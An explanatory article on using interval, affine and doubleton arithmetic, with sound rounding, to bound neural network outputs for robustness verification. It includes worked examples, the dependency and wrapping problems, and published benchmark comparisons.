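# Interval arithmetic and rational arithmetic for bounding the outputs of neural networks

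## Intervals, networks and what a sound bound is

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, giving each quantity, including the result, a lower and an upper limit. If a metal plate is between 2 and 3 metres long and between 4 and 5 metres wide, its area is between 8 and 15 square metres. Numerical analysts developed the method in the mid-twentieth century to control measurement and rounding errors. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, because one interval calculation can bound a network's outputs for infinitely many inputs.

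Such limits amount to a proof only if rounding errors cannot make them wrong, and computers round most of what they calculate. One remedy is to keep using the computer's ordinary rounded numbers but round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The other is rational arithmetic, which represents each number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length and calculates with these fractions exactly.

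An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers x with a ≤ x ≤ b. A box is a list of intervals, one for each input of a network or one for each neuron in a layer. Two intervals make a rectangle, three make a rectangular block, and an image with a thousand pixels needs a box of a thousand intervals.

### What a network computes, and the question about it

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Every neuron in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant, the bias. This part of the work is an affine function. The neuron then applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Apart from the numbering of the layers, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, write the whole network as

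z₀ = x,  zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k,  N(x) = Wₖ₊₁ zₖ + bₖ₊₁,

where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights, b is a list of biases and σ is the activation function. The last layer has no activation. The most common choice for σ is ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 turns the inputs (3, 1) into 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, and ReLU passes the 5.5 on. For the inputs (1, 3) the sum is −0.5 and the neuron's output is 0.

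A classifier outputs a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Running it gives the answer for one input, while verification concerns which outputs are possible for inputs anywhere in a region, here a box. Testing individual points cannot settle this because the box contains infinitely many.

Whether a network is robust to small changes in its input is a question of this kind. Image classifiers can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice, and such an altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), defines a network as robust if every altered input within a distance Δ of the original gets the same class as the original. The distance can be the sum of the changes in all coordinates, the Euclidean length, or the largest change in any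 single coordinate. With the largest-change distance, the permitted inputs form a box. For an original input (0.5, 0.2) and a limit Δ of 0.1, the box consists of the intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. For the other two distances the region is a diamond or a ball, which a verifier can enclose in a box that also contains some inputs outside the region. The size of the limit is a matter of judgement. Meng and colleagues point out that a tiny limit makes the result uninformative, while a large one may allow changes so big that another class is the reasonable answer.

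The scores can be compared by checking the signs of their differences. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add an affine layer that subtracts each score from the score of the class that the network gave the original input. If the three scores at the original input are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the differences from the two rival classes are 0.7 and 1.8. The network is robust at this input if neither difference falls below zero anywhere in the region, so a proof of robustness needs only a lower limit for each difference.

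### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. The verifiers that Szász and colleagues consider can return true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. A search for adversarial examples that returns true when it finds none is also complete, because a robust network has none to find. It is not sound, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist.

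Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use "sound" and "complete" more strictly. They also require that a sound algorithm produce only genuine counterexamples, and that a complete one settle every case in finite time, by a proof or a counterexample. Under both usages, a sound verifier never declares a false property proved, which is the requirement that matters most for safety.

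A bound is sound if no possible output lies outside it. If a network's outputs on some box of inputs fill the interval [0.2, 0.9], then [0, 1] and [−1000, 1000] are both sound bounds. The interval [0.21, 0.9] is tighter than either but unsound, even though its lower end is off by only 0.01. A verifier may give up some tightness, but its bounds must still be sound.

Suppose a verifier has a sound bound [ℓ, u] on one of the score differences. If ℓ ≥ 0, the difference is never negative in the region. If u < 0, it is negative everywhere in the region and the property fails. If ℓ < 0 ≤ u, the bound is inconclusive. This can happen even when the property is true, so Boetius and colleagues class interval arithmetic as incomplete. Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, and all known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Meng and colleagues found that the more recent tools in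 their survey commonly gave up completeness to keep soundness and speed.

### Where interval arithmetic comes from

Two-sided bounds go back to antiquity, when Archimedes enclosed π between 223/71 and 22/7. The bibliography *Early Papers on Interval Computations* traces interval arithmetic to several partly independent inventors, including Vladimir Bradis, who stated rules for positive quantities in 1927, Rosalind Cicely Young, Paul Dwyer, Mieczysław Warmus and, in 1958, Teruo Sunaga. The usual starting date, though, is 1966, when Ramon Moore published *Interval Analysis*. According to Hansen (2001), in *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*, Moore had the idea in the spring of 1958, had described a computer implementation by January 1959 and wrote his Stanford dissertation on it in 1962. Alefeld, in *Ramon E. Moore and 45 Years of Interval Analysis*, considers *Interval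 Analysis* the first book to collect the results known up to then, both Moore's and others'. IEEE (2015) standardised the basic operations as IEEE 1788. It made the standard inactive in March 2026 under its rule for standards not revised in ten years, but a simplified version from 2017 remains in force.

### Two ways to store an interval

A program can store an interval as its two endpoints, or as its midpoint m together with its radius r, half the width. Rall (1980), in *Representations of Intervals and Optimal Error Bounds*, gives the conversions:

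m = (a + b)/2,  r = (b − a)/2,  and back again  a = m − r,  b = m + r.

The interval [−1, 4] has midpoint 1.5 and radius 2.5, so it can also be written as 1.5 ± 2.5. Rall gives the example of an integral for which a numerical method yields the limits 4.3306334 and 4.3452908, or 4.3379621 ± 0.0073287.

Each form suits different operations. In midpoint form, adding two intervals adds their midpoints and their radii. Subtracting them subtracts the midpoints but still adds the radii, because uncertainty about the second number does not cancel uncertainty about the first. Multiplying by a constant k turns m ± r into km ± |k|r. The affine part of a neuron can therefore be bounded in one step. The midpoint of the bound is the value of the affine part at the midpoints of the inputs, and the radius is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For the neuron with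 weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 on the box of [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3], the midpoint is 2·0.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the radius is 2·0.1 + 1·0.1 = 0.3, so the sum lies in [1.0, 1.6]. Multiplying two intervals is awkward in midpoint form, since Rall's formula for the product contains many absolute values. ReLU is also easier to apply to endpoints.

### The rules

Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives interval arithmetic from basic facts about inequalities. If a ≤ x ≤ b and c ≤ y ≤ d, then adding the inequalities gives a + c ≤ x + y ≤ b + d. Changing signs reverses an inequality, so −b ≤ −x ≤ −a. The table lists the resulting rules, along with those for the maximum and for monotone functions, which only rise or only fall.

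| Operation | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] | [1, 2] + [−3, 5] = [−2, 7] |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] | [1, 2] − [−3, 5] = [−4, 5] |
| [a, b] · [c, d] | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | [−2, 3] · [−1, 4] = [−8, 12] |
| k · [a, b] | [ka, kb] if k ≥ 0, [kb, ka] if k < 0 | −3 · [−1, 2] = [−6, 3] |
| [a, b] / [c, d], zero not in [c, d] | [a, b] · [1/d, 1/c] | [−1, 6] / [2, 4] = [−1/2, 3] |
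| max([a, b], [c, d]) | [max(a, c), max(b, d)] | max([−1, 4], [2, 3]) = [2, 4] |
| f([a, b]), f rising | [f(a), f(b)] | ReLU([−2, 3]) = [0, 3] |
| f([a, b]), f falling | [f(b), f(a)] | for f(x) = 1/x, f([2, 4]) = [1/4, 1/2] |

In subtraction, the smallest difference is the lower endpoint of the first interval minus the upper endpoint of the second, and the largest is the upper endpoint of the first minus the lower endpoint of the second. In the multiplication example, the four endpoint products are 2, −8, −3 and 12, so the limits are −8 and 12. The −8 comes from the lower endpoint of the first interval and the upper endpoint of the second, so multiplying only lower by lower and upper by upper would have given [2, 12] and missed half of the range. The four endpoint products always suffice because, for a fixed y, the product xy is linear in x and reaches its extremes at the ends of the interval,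 and the same holds for y when x is fixed.

The divisor interval must exclude zero, because 1/y is unbounded near zero. When the divisor contains zero, Harapanahalli and colleagues' toolbox returns [−∞, +∞], which is sound but doesn't restrict the quotient. In the table's example, the reciprocal of [2, 4] is [1/4, 1/2]. Multiplying its endpoints by −1 and 6 gives −1/4, −1/2, 3/2 and 3, so the quotient is [−1/2, 3].

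A ReLU network needs few of these rules, because its affine layers use only addition and multiplication by constants, and ReLU is a rising function. The rule for rising functions also covers the older activation functions sigmoid and tanh. The maximum rule is for networks with max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest number in each group of neighbours. If a function changes direction inside the interval, the program has to check the turning point as well as the endpoints. For example, the square of a number in [−1, 2] can be anything from 0 to 4, but the endpoints alone would give 1 to 4.

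### Why the bound holds for a whole network

Every rule in the table has the inclusion property, meaning that the resulting interval contains every number the operation can produce from numbers in the operand intervals. A network is a chain of such operations, so by induction the property also holds for the whole network.

A network's calculation can be written as a list of values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, where each vⱼ is an input, a constant (a weight or a bias), or the result of one elementary operation on earlier values. The interval calculation produces a matching list of intervals V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ. For an input, Vⱼ is the corresponding side of the box. For a constant c, it is [c, c]. For an operation, it is the result of applying that operation's interval rule to the corresponding earlier intervals. The claim is that for every input x in the box, each value vⱼ(x) lies in Vⱼ.

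Fix any x in the box, and suppose that vᵢ(x) lies in Vᵢ for every step i before step j. If vⱼ is an input, vⱼ(x) lies in Vⱼ because x lies in the box, and if vⱼ is a constant, Vⱼ contains it by construction. Otherwise vⱼ = g(vₚ, v_q) for some operation g and two earlier steps p and q. By the inclusion property of the rule for g, Vⱼ contains g(s, t) for every s in Vₚ and every t in V_q, so it contains g(vₚ(x), v_q(x)), which is vⱼ(x). The same argument works for an operation on one value, such as ReLU. By induction, vⱼ(x) lies in Vⱼ for every step j, including the steps that give the outputs. Since x was arbitrary, no input in the box can produce an output outside the final intervals.

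Harapanahalli and colleagues state this as a theorem about compositions of functions. They add a second property, monotonicity, which means that if one input interval lies inside another, its output interval also lies inside the other's. Containment doesn't depend on monotonicity, but monotonicity guarantees that when a verifier splits a box into pieces, the bound on each piece is no looser than the bound on the whole box.

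The induction also holds if a program replaces some Vⱼ with a larger interval, since every later step goes through unchanged. But if the replacement is even slightly smaller than Vⱼ, the assumption for the next step may fail, and the rest of the proof would then fail too.

### The dependency problem

For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule takes only the two intervals as input, not the fact that both operands are the same number, so it returns the range of x − y for two unrelated numbers between 0 and 1. This widening, which comes from treating repeated uses of one variable as independent, is called the dependency problem.

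The result of interval arithmetic depends on how one writes the formula. Harapanahalli and colleagues compare (x + 1)² with its expanded form, x² + 2x + 1, for x in [−1, 1]. The first form contains x once and gives [0, 4], the exact range. The second gives [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + 1 = [−1, 4], so a quantity that is never negative gets a negative lower bound.

In a network, the problem begins after the first layer. Each input occurs only once in a single affine neuron, so the interval for that neuron's sum is exact. But every input feeds many neurons, so their outputs are related, and a box loses this relationship because it lists each neuron's range separately. Consider one hidden neuron h = ReLU(x) with x in [0, 1], and two classes with scores 2h and h. The first score is never lower than the second. Bounded separately, however, the scores have ranges [0, 2] and [0, 1], so their difference has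 the bound [−1, 2] and the verifier returns "unknown". If the verifier first merges the subtraction into the last layer, the difference becomes (2 − 1)h = h, and its range of [0, 1] completes the proof. The subtraction layer of Szász and colleagues therefore allows tighter bounds as well as simpler notation, provided the verifier merges it with the layer before. Merging doesn't help when two different hidden neurons compute the same ReLU(x) and the output is their difference. The box then contains [0, 1] twice and gives the bound [−1, 1], although the true difference is always 0.

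An interval can also be wide because the true range of results is wide. Moore computes a sequence of integrals that satisfy Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁, with I₀ = 0.63212… Starting from the interval [0.63, 0.64], the rules give [0.36, 0.37] for I₁, [0.26, 0.28] for I₂ and [0.16, 0.22] for I₃. By I₇ the interval has grown to [−39.6, 10.8], although the true value is 0.11238… Each variable occurs only once per step, so dependency does not widen the intervals. Step n multiplies the width by n, so seven steps multiply it by 5,040, and starting values in [0.63, 0.64] really can put I₇ anywhere in the final interval. Moore then runs the recurrence backwards from [0.11, 0.12] for I₇, which divides the width by n at each step, and obtains I₀ to within about two millionths. A network with large weights can amplify small input changes in the same way as the forward calculation. In that case a better bounding method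 would not narrow the interval, because the network's outputs really do vary that much.

Cutting the region into pieces reduces the dependency problem. On [0, ½] and on [½, 1] the rule gives [−½, ½] for x − x, and with n equal pieces it gives [−1/n, 1/n]. Verifiers use this in branch and bound. They bound the output on a box, and if the bound is too loose to settle the property, they split the box and repeat the process on each part. Boetius and colleagues name interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the input box as one version that yields a complete verifier. That can be true only for properties that hold by some positive margin. If the property is x − x ≥ 0, the lower bound with n equal pieces is −1/n, which is below 0 for every n, so the program never stops splitting.

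### Floating-point numbers

The rules and the induction assume exact real numbers, but computers mostly work with floating-point numbers. A floating-point number has the form s · 2ᵉ, where the significand s has a fixed number of binary digits and the exponent e sets the scale. The two common formats are binary32 (single precision) and binary64 (double precision). According to Szász and colleagues, binary32 stores 23 bits for the significand and 8 for the exponent, and binary64 stores 52 and 11, plus a sign bit in each. The first digit of a normalised binary significand is always 1, so the formats do not store it, giving normalised numbers 24 and 53 significant bits, respectively.

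Most exact results are not floating-point numbers, so the processor must round them. By default it rounds to nearest, which means choosing the closest floating-point number or, in a tie, the one whose last significand bit is 0. Even 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, so binary32 stores it as about 0.1000000015. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, neighbouring binary32 numbers are 2 apart. This puts 2²⁴ + 1 halfway between two of them, and the tie rule rounds it down to 2²⁴.

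The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of addition. In binary64, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues use these two sums and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64. Every affine neuron computes a sum, often of hundreds of terms, so its exact output can depend on the number format and the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

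Rounding can also make a bound unsound. Let y = 2²⁴ + x with x in [0, 1]. The true range of y is [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 1], but a program that computes both endpoints in binary32 with rounding to nearest gets 2²⁴ for each, so its interval excludes every other value of y. The same error occurs with small numbers, as when 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1. Outward rounding, which rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, would give [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] for y, which is slightly too wide but contains the true range. Exact fractions would give the true range itself.

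Moore treated safe rounding as part of the method from the start, and he recalls a physicist who blamed rounding for some puzzling results. A second run in rounded interval arithmetic showed that rounding had changed no result by more than one unit in the sixth digit, and the fault turned out to be in the physical model. Researchers in neural network verification were slower to adopt safe rounding. Meng and colleagues surveyed 39 works, only a few of which dealt with floating-point errors. Harapanahalli and colleagues, whose toolbox stores each interval as two binary64 numbers, left these errors to future work. Omitting safe rounding will rarely change the verdict when the lower limit on a score difference is 0.7, but it may when the limit is a few millionths, and without safe rounding the user cannot tell when the errors have added up to that much.

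A bound can hold for the real-arithmetic network, which is the mathematical function without any rounding, or for the deployed network, which is the program as it runs with a particular number format, order of operations and hardware. Szász and colleagues observe that sound verifiers have targeted the real-arithmetic network. Interval analysis can also be applied to the deployed one. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines intervals as sets of floating-point numbers, with one extra element that covers all values including undefined results, and states that the resulting bounds are sound for the network's floating-point outputs.

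A bound can be right for one of the two networks and wrong for the other. In the example with 2²⁴ + x, the interval that contains only 2²⁴ is unsound for the real-arithmetic sum but exact for a binary32 program, which returns 2²⁴ for every x between 0 and 1. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier that computes in binary64 obtains the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the mathematical expression but excludes the 0 that a binary32 deployment returns.

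## A small network bounded by hand

The network below is small enough to bound on paper, yet interval arithmetic fails to prove a simple true property of it. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ − h₂.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the interval rules to the input box layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], which ReLU leaves unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU cuts to [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first puts y in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

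We can find the true range by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately. The sum is never negative, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ in both cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which takes every value from 0 to 2. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which also stays between 0 and 2. The true range is therefore [0, 2]. So y is never negative, but a verifier using the lower bound of −1 can't prove this and has to return "unknown".

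For y to equal −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ is 1. But h₁ is 0 only at the input (0, 0), and h₂ is 1 only at (1, 0), so x₁ would have to be 0 and 1 at once. Both hidden neurons use both inputs, but only the repetition of x₁ makes the lower bound too low. If the neurons shared the same value of x₁ but could use different values of x₂, h₁ would still be at least x₁ and h₂ at most x₁, so y could not fall below 0. If they shared only x₂, y could still be −1, with x₂ = 0 in both neurons and x₁ equal to 0 in h₁ and 1 in h₂. The upper bound of 2 is exact because h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 both occur at (1, 1).

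### The algorithm for a whole layer

The midpoint rule for one neuron extends to a whole layer. Let m be the list of input midpoints and r the list of input radii. A layer Wx + b then has output midpoints Wm + b and output radii |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights with every minus sign removed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the algorithm in this form. For each layer, with lower endpoints l and upper endpoints u:

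1. Compute m = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2.
2. Compute the new midpoints Wm + b and the new radii |W|r.
3. Subtract the radii from the midpoints to get the new lower endpoints, and add them to get the upper ones.
4. Apply the activation function to every endpoint, except after the last layer.

In the example, the first layer has weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no biases. Both inputs have midpoint ½ and radius ½, so the new midpoints are (1, 0) and the new radii are (1, 1), which gives the intervals [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. After ReLU, the intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1], with midpoints (1, ½) and radii (1, ½). The output row (1, −1) then gives midpoint ½ and radius 3/2, which is [−1, 2] again.

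A program can also work on endpoints throughout, by separating the positive weights W⁺ from the negative weights W⁻, as Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) do in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Negative weights swap the endpoints of their inputs, so the lower endpoints of the layer are W⁺l + W⁻u + b. Both forms give the same result. Putting l = m − r and u = m + r into the endpoint form gives

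W⁺(m − r) + W⁻(m + r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)m + b − (W⁺ − W⁻)r = (Wm + b) − |W|r,

because W⁺ + W⁻ = W and W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. The upper endpoints work out in the same way, with a plus sign before |W|r.

The midpoint form is faster than the endpoint form because it needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. An ordinary pass needs one, and these multiplications take up most of the time, so IBP in the midpoint form takes about as long as two ordinary passes. Gowal and colleagues timed the training of a small image classifier on one graphics processor. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds for each pass through the data, and training with IBP bounds took 3.5 seconds. Adversarial training, which searches in seven steps for a damaging change to each image, took 8.5 seconds, and a method that derives its bounds from a linear program took two minutes.

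### Splitting the input box

Cutting the range of x₁ at ½ gives two boxes. In the left box, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 3/2] and x₁ − x₂ in [−1, ½], so y lies in [−½, 3/2]. In the right box, x₁ + x₂ lies in [½, 2] and x₁ − x₂ in [−½, 1], so y lies in [−½, 2]. The two boxes cover all the inputs, so the lower bound on y rises from −1 to −½.

The bound improves because the two copies of x₁ can now differ by at most ½. With n equal strips, they can differ by at most 1/n. On the strip from a to a + 1/n, h₁ is at least a and h₂ is at most a + 1/n, so the lower bound on y is −1/n. A hundred strips are enough to prove that y ≥ −0.01, but no finite number is enough to prove that y ≥ 0, just as with x − x ≥ 0.

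Splitting x₂ would not have helped. In the strip with the smallest values of x₂, x₁ still runs from 0 to 1, so h₁ can be 0 and h₂ can come as close to 1 as before.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in this way for any network of this type. They use a Lipschitz constant of the interval calculation, a number L for which the output interval is at most L times as wide as the widest input interval. If the original box has width w and the program cuts every side into N equal parts, the combined output interval exceeds the true range by at most 2Lw/N. In the example, L = 4 works because each hidden interval is at most twice as wide as the widest input and the output adds the two widths. The bound is then 8/N, while the actual excess is 1/N.

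The amount of computation depends on the number of boxes, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of d inputs into N parts produces Nᵈ boxes, so 100 parts per input means 10,000 boxes for two inputs and ten billion for five. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving each of them gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits.

Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits only the inconclusive boxes. ReluVal, the verifier of Wang and colleagues, also tests the midpoint of each box for a real violation. For each input, it multiplies an upper bound on how steeply the output can change by the width of that input's interval, then halves the input with the largest product. In the example, h₁ always has slope 1 in both inputs, while the slope of the ReLU in h₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The slope of y is therefore in [0, 1] for x₁ and in [1, 2] for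 x₂. The rule picks x₂, but splitting x₂ does not help.

However, the same slopes prove the property directly. Neither slope can be negative, so y never falls when an input rises. Its minimum is therefore at (0, 0) and its maximum at (1, 1), and evaluating the network at these two points gives the exact range [0, 2]. ReluVal includes a similar monotonicity check, which reduced the number of splits in the paper's experiments. Over a large box, most networks' outputs rise in some places and fall in others, so the check becomes useful only after some splitting.

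ReluVal did best on networks with few inputs. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. ReluVal settled all 15 properties that Wang and colleagues tried and was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, a verifier built on a constraint solver. Within 4 hours, it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled after 5 days. On a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, it verified only 39.4% of 5,000 test images when each pixel value could change by at most 5.

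Eight years earlier, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) had also put intervals through a network, but they refined a different part of the calculation, the enclosure of the sigmoid activation function. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* studies a network with three hidden sigmoid neurons that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. They enclosed the sigmoid curve in a staircase of boxes of width p. The curve's slope is never more than ¼, so it rises by at most p/4 over each step. A constraint solver then looked for input intervals whose output could break the set limits. If the real network kept within the limits at the midpoint of those intervals, the program divided p by 1.1 and tried again.

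In this way they proved that the prediction always stays within 0.575 metres of the centre, and found a real violation of a 0.55-metre limit. The training data stayed within 0.35 metres, so even the proved limit was about 64% too wide for the application. Starting with a finer staircase slowed the solver. Checking a limit of 0.65 metres took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

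### Affine arithmetic

Instead of cutting up the box, a program can keep track of which quantities share a variable. Affine arithmetic writes every quantity as a constant plus multiples of symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Each symbol stands for one source of uncertainty, and when it appears in two quantities it has the same value in both. For the example,

x₁ = ½ + ½e₁,  x₂ = ½ + ½e₂,
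x₁ + x₂ = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂,
x₁ − x₂ = ½e₁ − ½e₂.

The range of such an expression is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The sum x₁ + x₂ has the range [0, 2], so ReLU doesn't change it and h₁ = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂ exactly.

The difference, z = x₁ − x₂, has the range [−1, 1]. ReLU bends at 0, inside this range, so no expression of this kind can describe it exactly. The remedy is a straight line plus an error term. ReLU(z) is equal to z/2 + |z|/2, and for z between −1 and 1 the term |z|/2 lies between 0 and ½, which is ¼ ± ¼. ReLU(z) is therefore z/2 + ¼ ± ¼. A new symbol e₃ stands for the error:

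h₂ = ¼ + ¼e₁ − ¼e₂ + ¼e₃,
y = h₁ − h₂ = ¾ + ¼e₁ + ¾e₂ − ¼e₃.

The absolute values of y's coefficients add up to 5/4, so y lies in [¾ − 5/4, ¾ + 5/4] = [−½, 2]. This single pass gives the same lower bound as IBP on two boxes. The improvement comes from e₁, whose coefficient ½ in h₁ partly cancels against ¼ in h₂, whereas interval arithmetic would have added the two.

No other straight line would give a better lower bound over the whole range of z. A line that is at least as high as ReLU at z = −1 and z = 1 must be at least ½ at z = 0. At the input (0, 0), where h₁ = 0 and z = 0, such a line still allows y to be −½. Splitting helps here too, because it shortens the range of z. With x₁ cut at ½, affine arithmetic gives lower bounds of −1/3 and −1/6 on the two boxes, while IBP gives −½ on both. But on the left box its upper bound is 5/3, looser than IBP's 3/2. The line and its error term allow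 negative values that ReLU never produces, and on this box they loosen the upper bound more than cancellation tightens it. A program can compute both intervals and keep their overlap.

Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues describe a family of such lines in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (2024). Each line rises from 0 at the lowest z to a fraction τ of the maximum at the highest z. The version used above has τ = 1. From their experiments, they recommend setting τ to roughly the share of z's range that is positive. In the example this share is ½, which gives a bound on y of [−¾, 2], worse than the bound from τ = 1.

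The symbolic intervals in ReluVal also keep track of shared variables, but they lose them when a ReLU's input can have either sign. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with inputs s in [4, 6] and t in [1, 5], hidden neurons 2s + 3t and s + t, and their difference as the output. Plain intervals give [0, 22], and splitting the range of t in half improves this to [2, 20]. Both hidden neurons are always positive, so the symbolic method simplifies the output to s + 2t and gives the exact range [6, 16]. In the network with x₁ and x₂, z can be negative, so the method has to replace h₂ by its constant bounds, 0 and 1. The bounds on y become x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂, which give the range [−1, 2], no better than IBP.

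### The wrapping effect

As (x₁, x₂) moves over the unit square, the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fills a diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). IBP gives a loose bound in the example because it replaces this diamond with the box [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which has twice the area. The box's corner (0, 1) is the impossible pair of hidden values that gives the bound of −1.

In a deeper network, each layer starts from the box around the previous layer's results, including points that no input can produce, and encloses the image of that whole box in another box. The resulting growth is called the wrapping effect.

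Layers that rotate their input by 45° show how fast the bounds can widen, even without any ReLUs. After one layer, the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] needs an upright box √2 times as wide. Rotating that box by another 45° requires a box twice as wide as the original square, although the square has only turned by 90° and fits its original outline. After eight layers, every point is back where it began, but the bounds are 16 times too wide.

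Krukowski and colleagues prove a general version for random orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections in n dimensions. Each such layer multiplies the width of the IBP box by about √(2n/π), while the tightest box around the true outputs widens by this factor only once, regardless of depth. With 100 neurons per layer the factor is about 8, so after five layers the IBP box is about 32,000 times as wide as the input box, and the tightest box is about 8 times as wide. The result requires random maps, since the identity map is orthogonal and doesn't widen the box at all. Trained networks are not random rotations, so the theorem explains why bounds can widen exponentially with depth but doesn't predict the width for any particular network.

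Affine arithmetic has no wrapping effect in affine layers. A rotation only changes the coefficients of the symbols, and after eight rotations they return to their original values. Verification papers usually call the set of points these expressions describe a zonotope, a shape with parallel opposite sides, such as the diamond above. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, a zonotope passes through an affine layer exactly and needs approximation only at a ReLU whose input range includes zero. Each of these ReLUs adds a symbol, so the expressions get longer and the calculation slower with depth.

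### Interval, doubleton and affine arithmetic compared

Krukowski and colleagues tested IBP and affine arithmetic against doubleton arithmetic, which mathematicians developed for enclosing the solutions of differential equations. A doubleton is a set of the form

{x + Cr + Qq : r in a box, q in another box}.

The term Cr tracks how the outputs depend on the original inputs, and Qq collects the errors made so far. An affine layer only multiplies x, C and Q by its weights and adds its biases to x, so it introduces no error. At a ReLU, the program merges the new errors with the old ones instead of adding a symbol for each. It then has to enclose them in a box again, but it can choose the directions of the box's axes to fit them closely. Because of the matrix calculations this requires, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the size of the largest hidden layer.

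The networks classified images from four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (colour images of digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and Digits (1,797 handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels). The Digits networks had four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The networks for the other three datasets were convolutional, in the sizes that Gowal and colleagues had used, which on CIFAR-10 have about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden neurons. Some networks were trained in the ordinary way and others with IBP bounds.

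The main experiment used inputs near a decision boundary, where the classifier changes its answer. The researchers took one image from each class, drew lines from one of them to the others and chose a point near the boundary on each line. Around each point they placed a box with the same radius ε in every coordinate and bounded the network's outputs with each arithmetic, controlling the rounding errors throughout. They averaged the width of the widest output interval over the points. For comparison, they ran the network on 1,000 random inputs from each box and recorded the smallest output box that contained all the results.

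Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave almost the same widths, both much smaller than those of IBP. The outputs were class probabilities, so an interval of width 1 contains no information, and IBP reached that width even for moderate ε. On the medium and large MNIST networks, the affine bounds were close to the ranges found by sampling. Since 1,000 random points will usually miss the extremes, affine arithmetic overestimates the true range by at most the gap between the two. Replacing half of the pixels in ten images with zero gave the same ordering. The widths appear only in plots with logarithmic axes, so the size of the advantage is hard to quantify.

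Doubleton arithmetic was too slow for the medium and large networks, and even for the small CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. Krukowski and colleagues therefore recommend affine arithmetic, which is as accurate and runs orders of magnitude faster on large networks. The gap between IBP and the other two arithmetics was smaller for networks trained with IBP bounds, and it shrank further as the training perturbations grew.

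Later comparisons have tested affine arithmetic, in the form of zonotopes, but not doubletons. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) reports running times for nine networks, with ten inputs at a time. IBP took between 0.03 and 0.11 seconds and a zonotope method between 0.07 and 1.28, so the zonotope method took from about twice to more than ten times as long.

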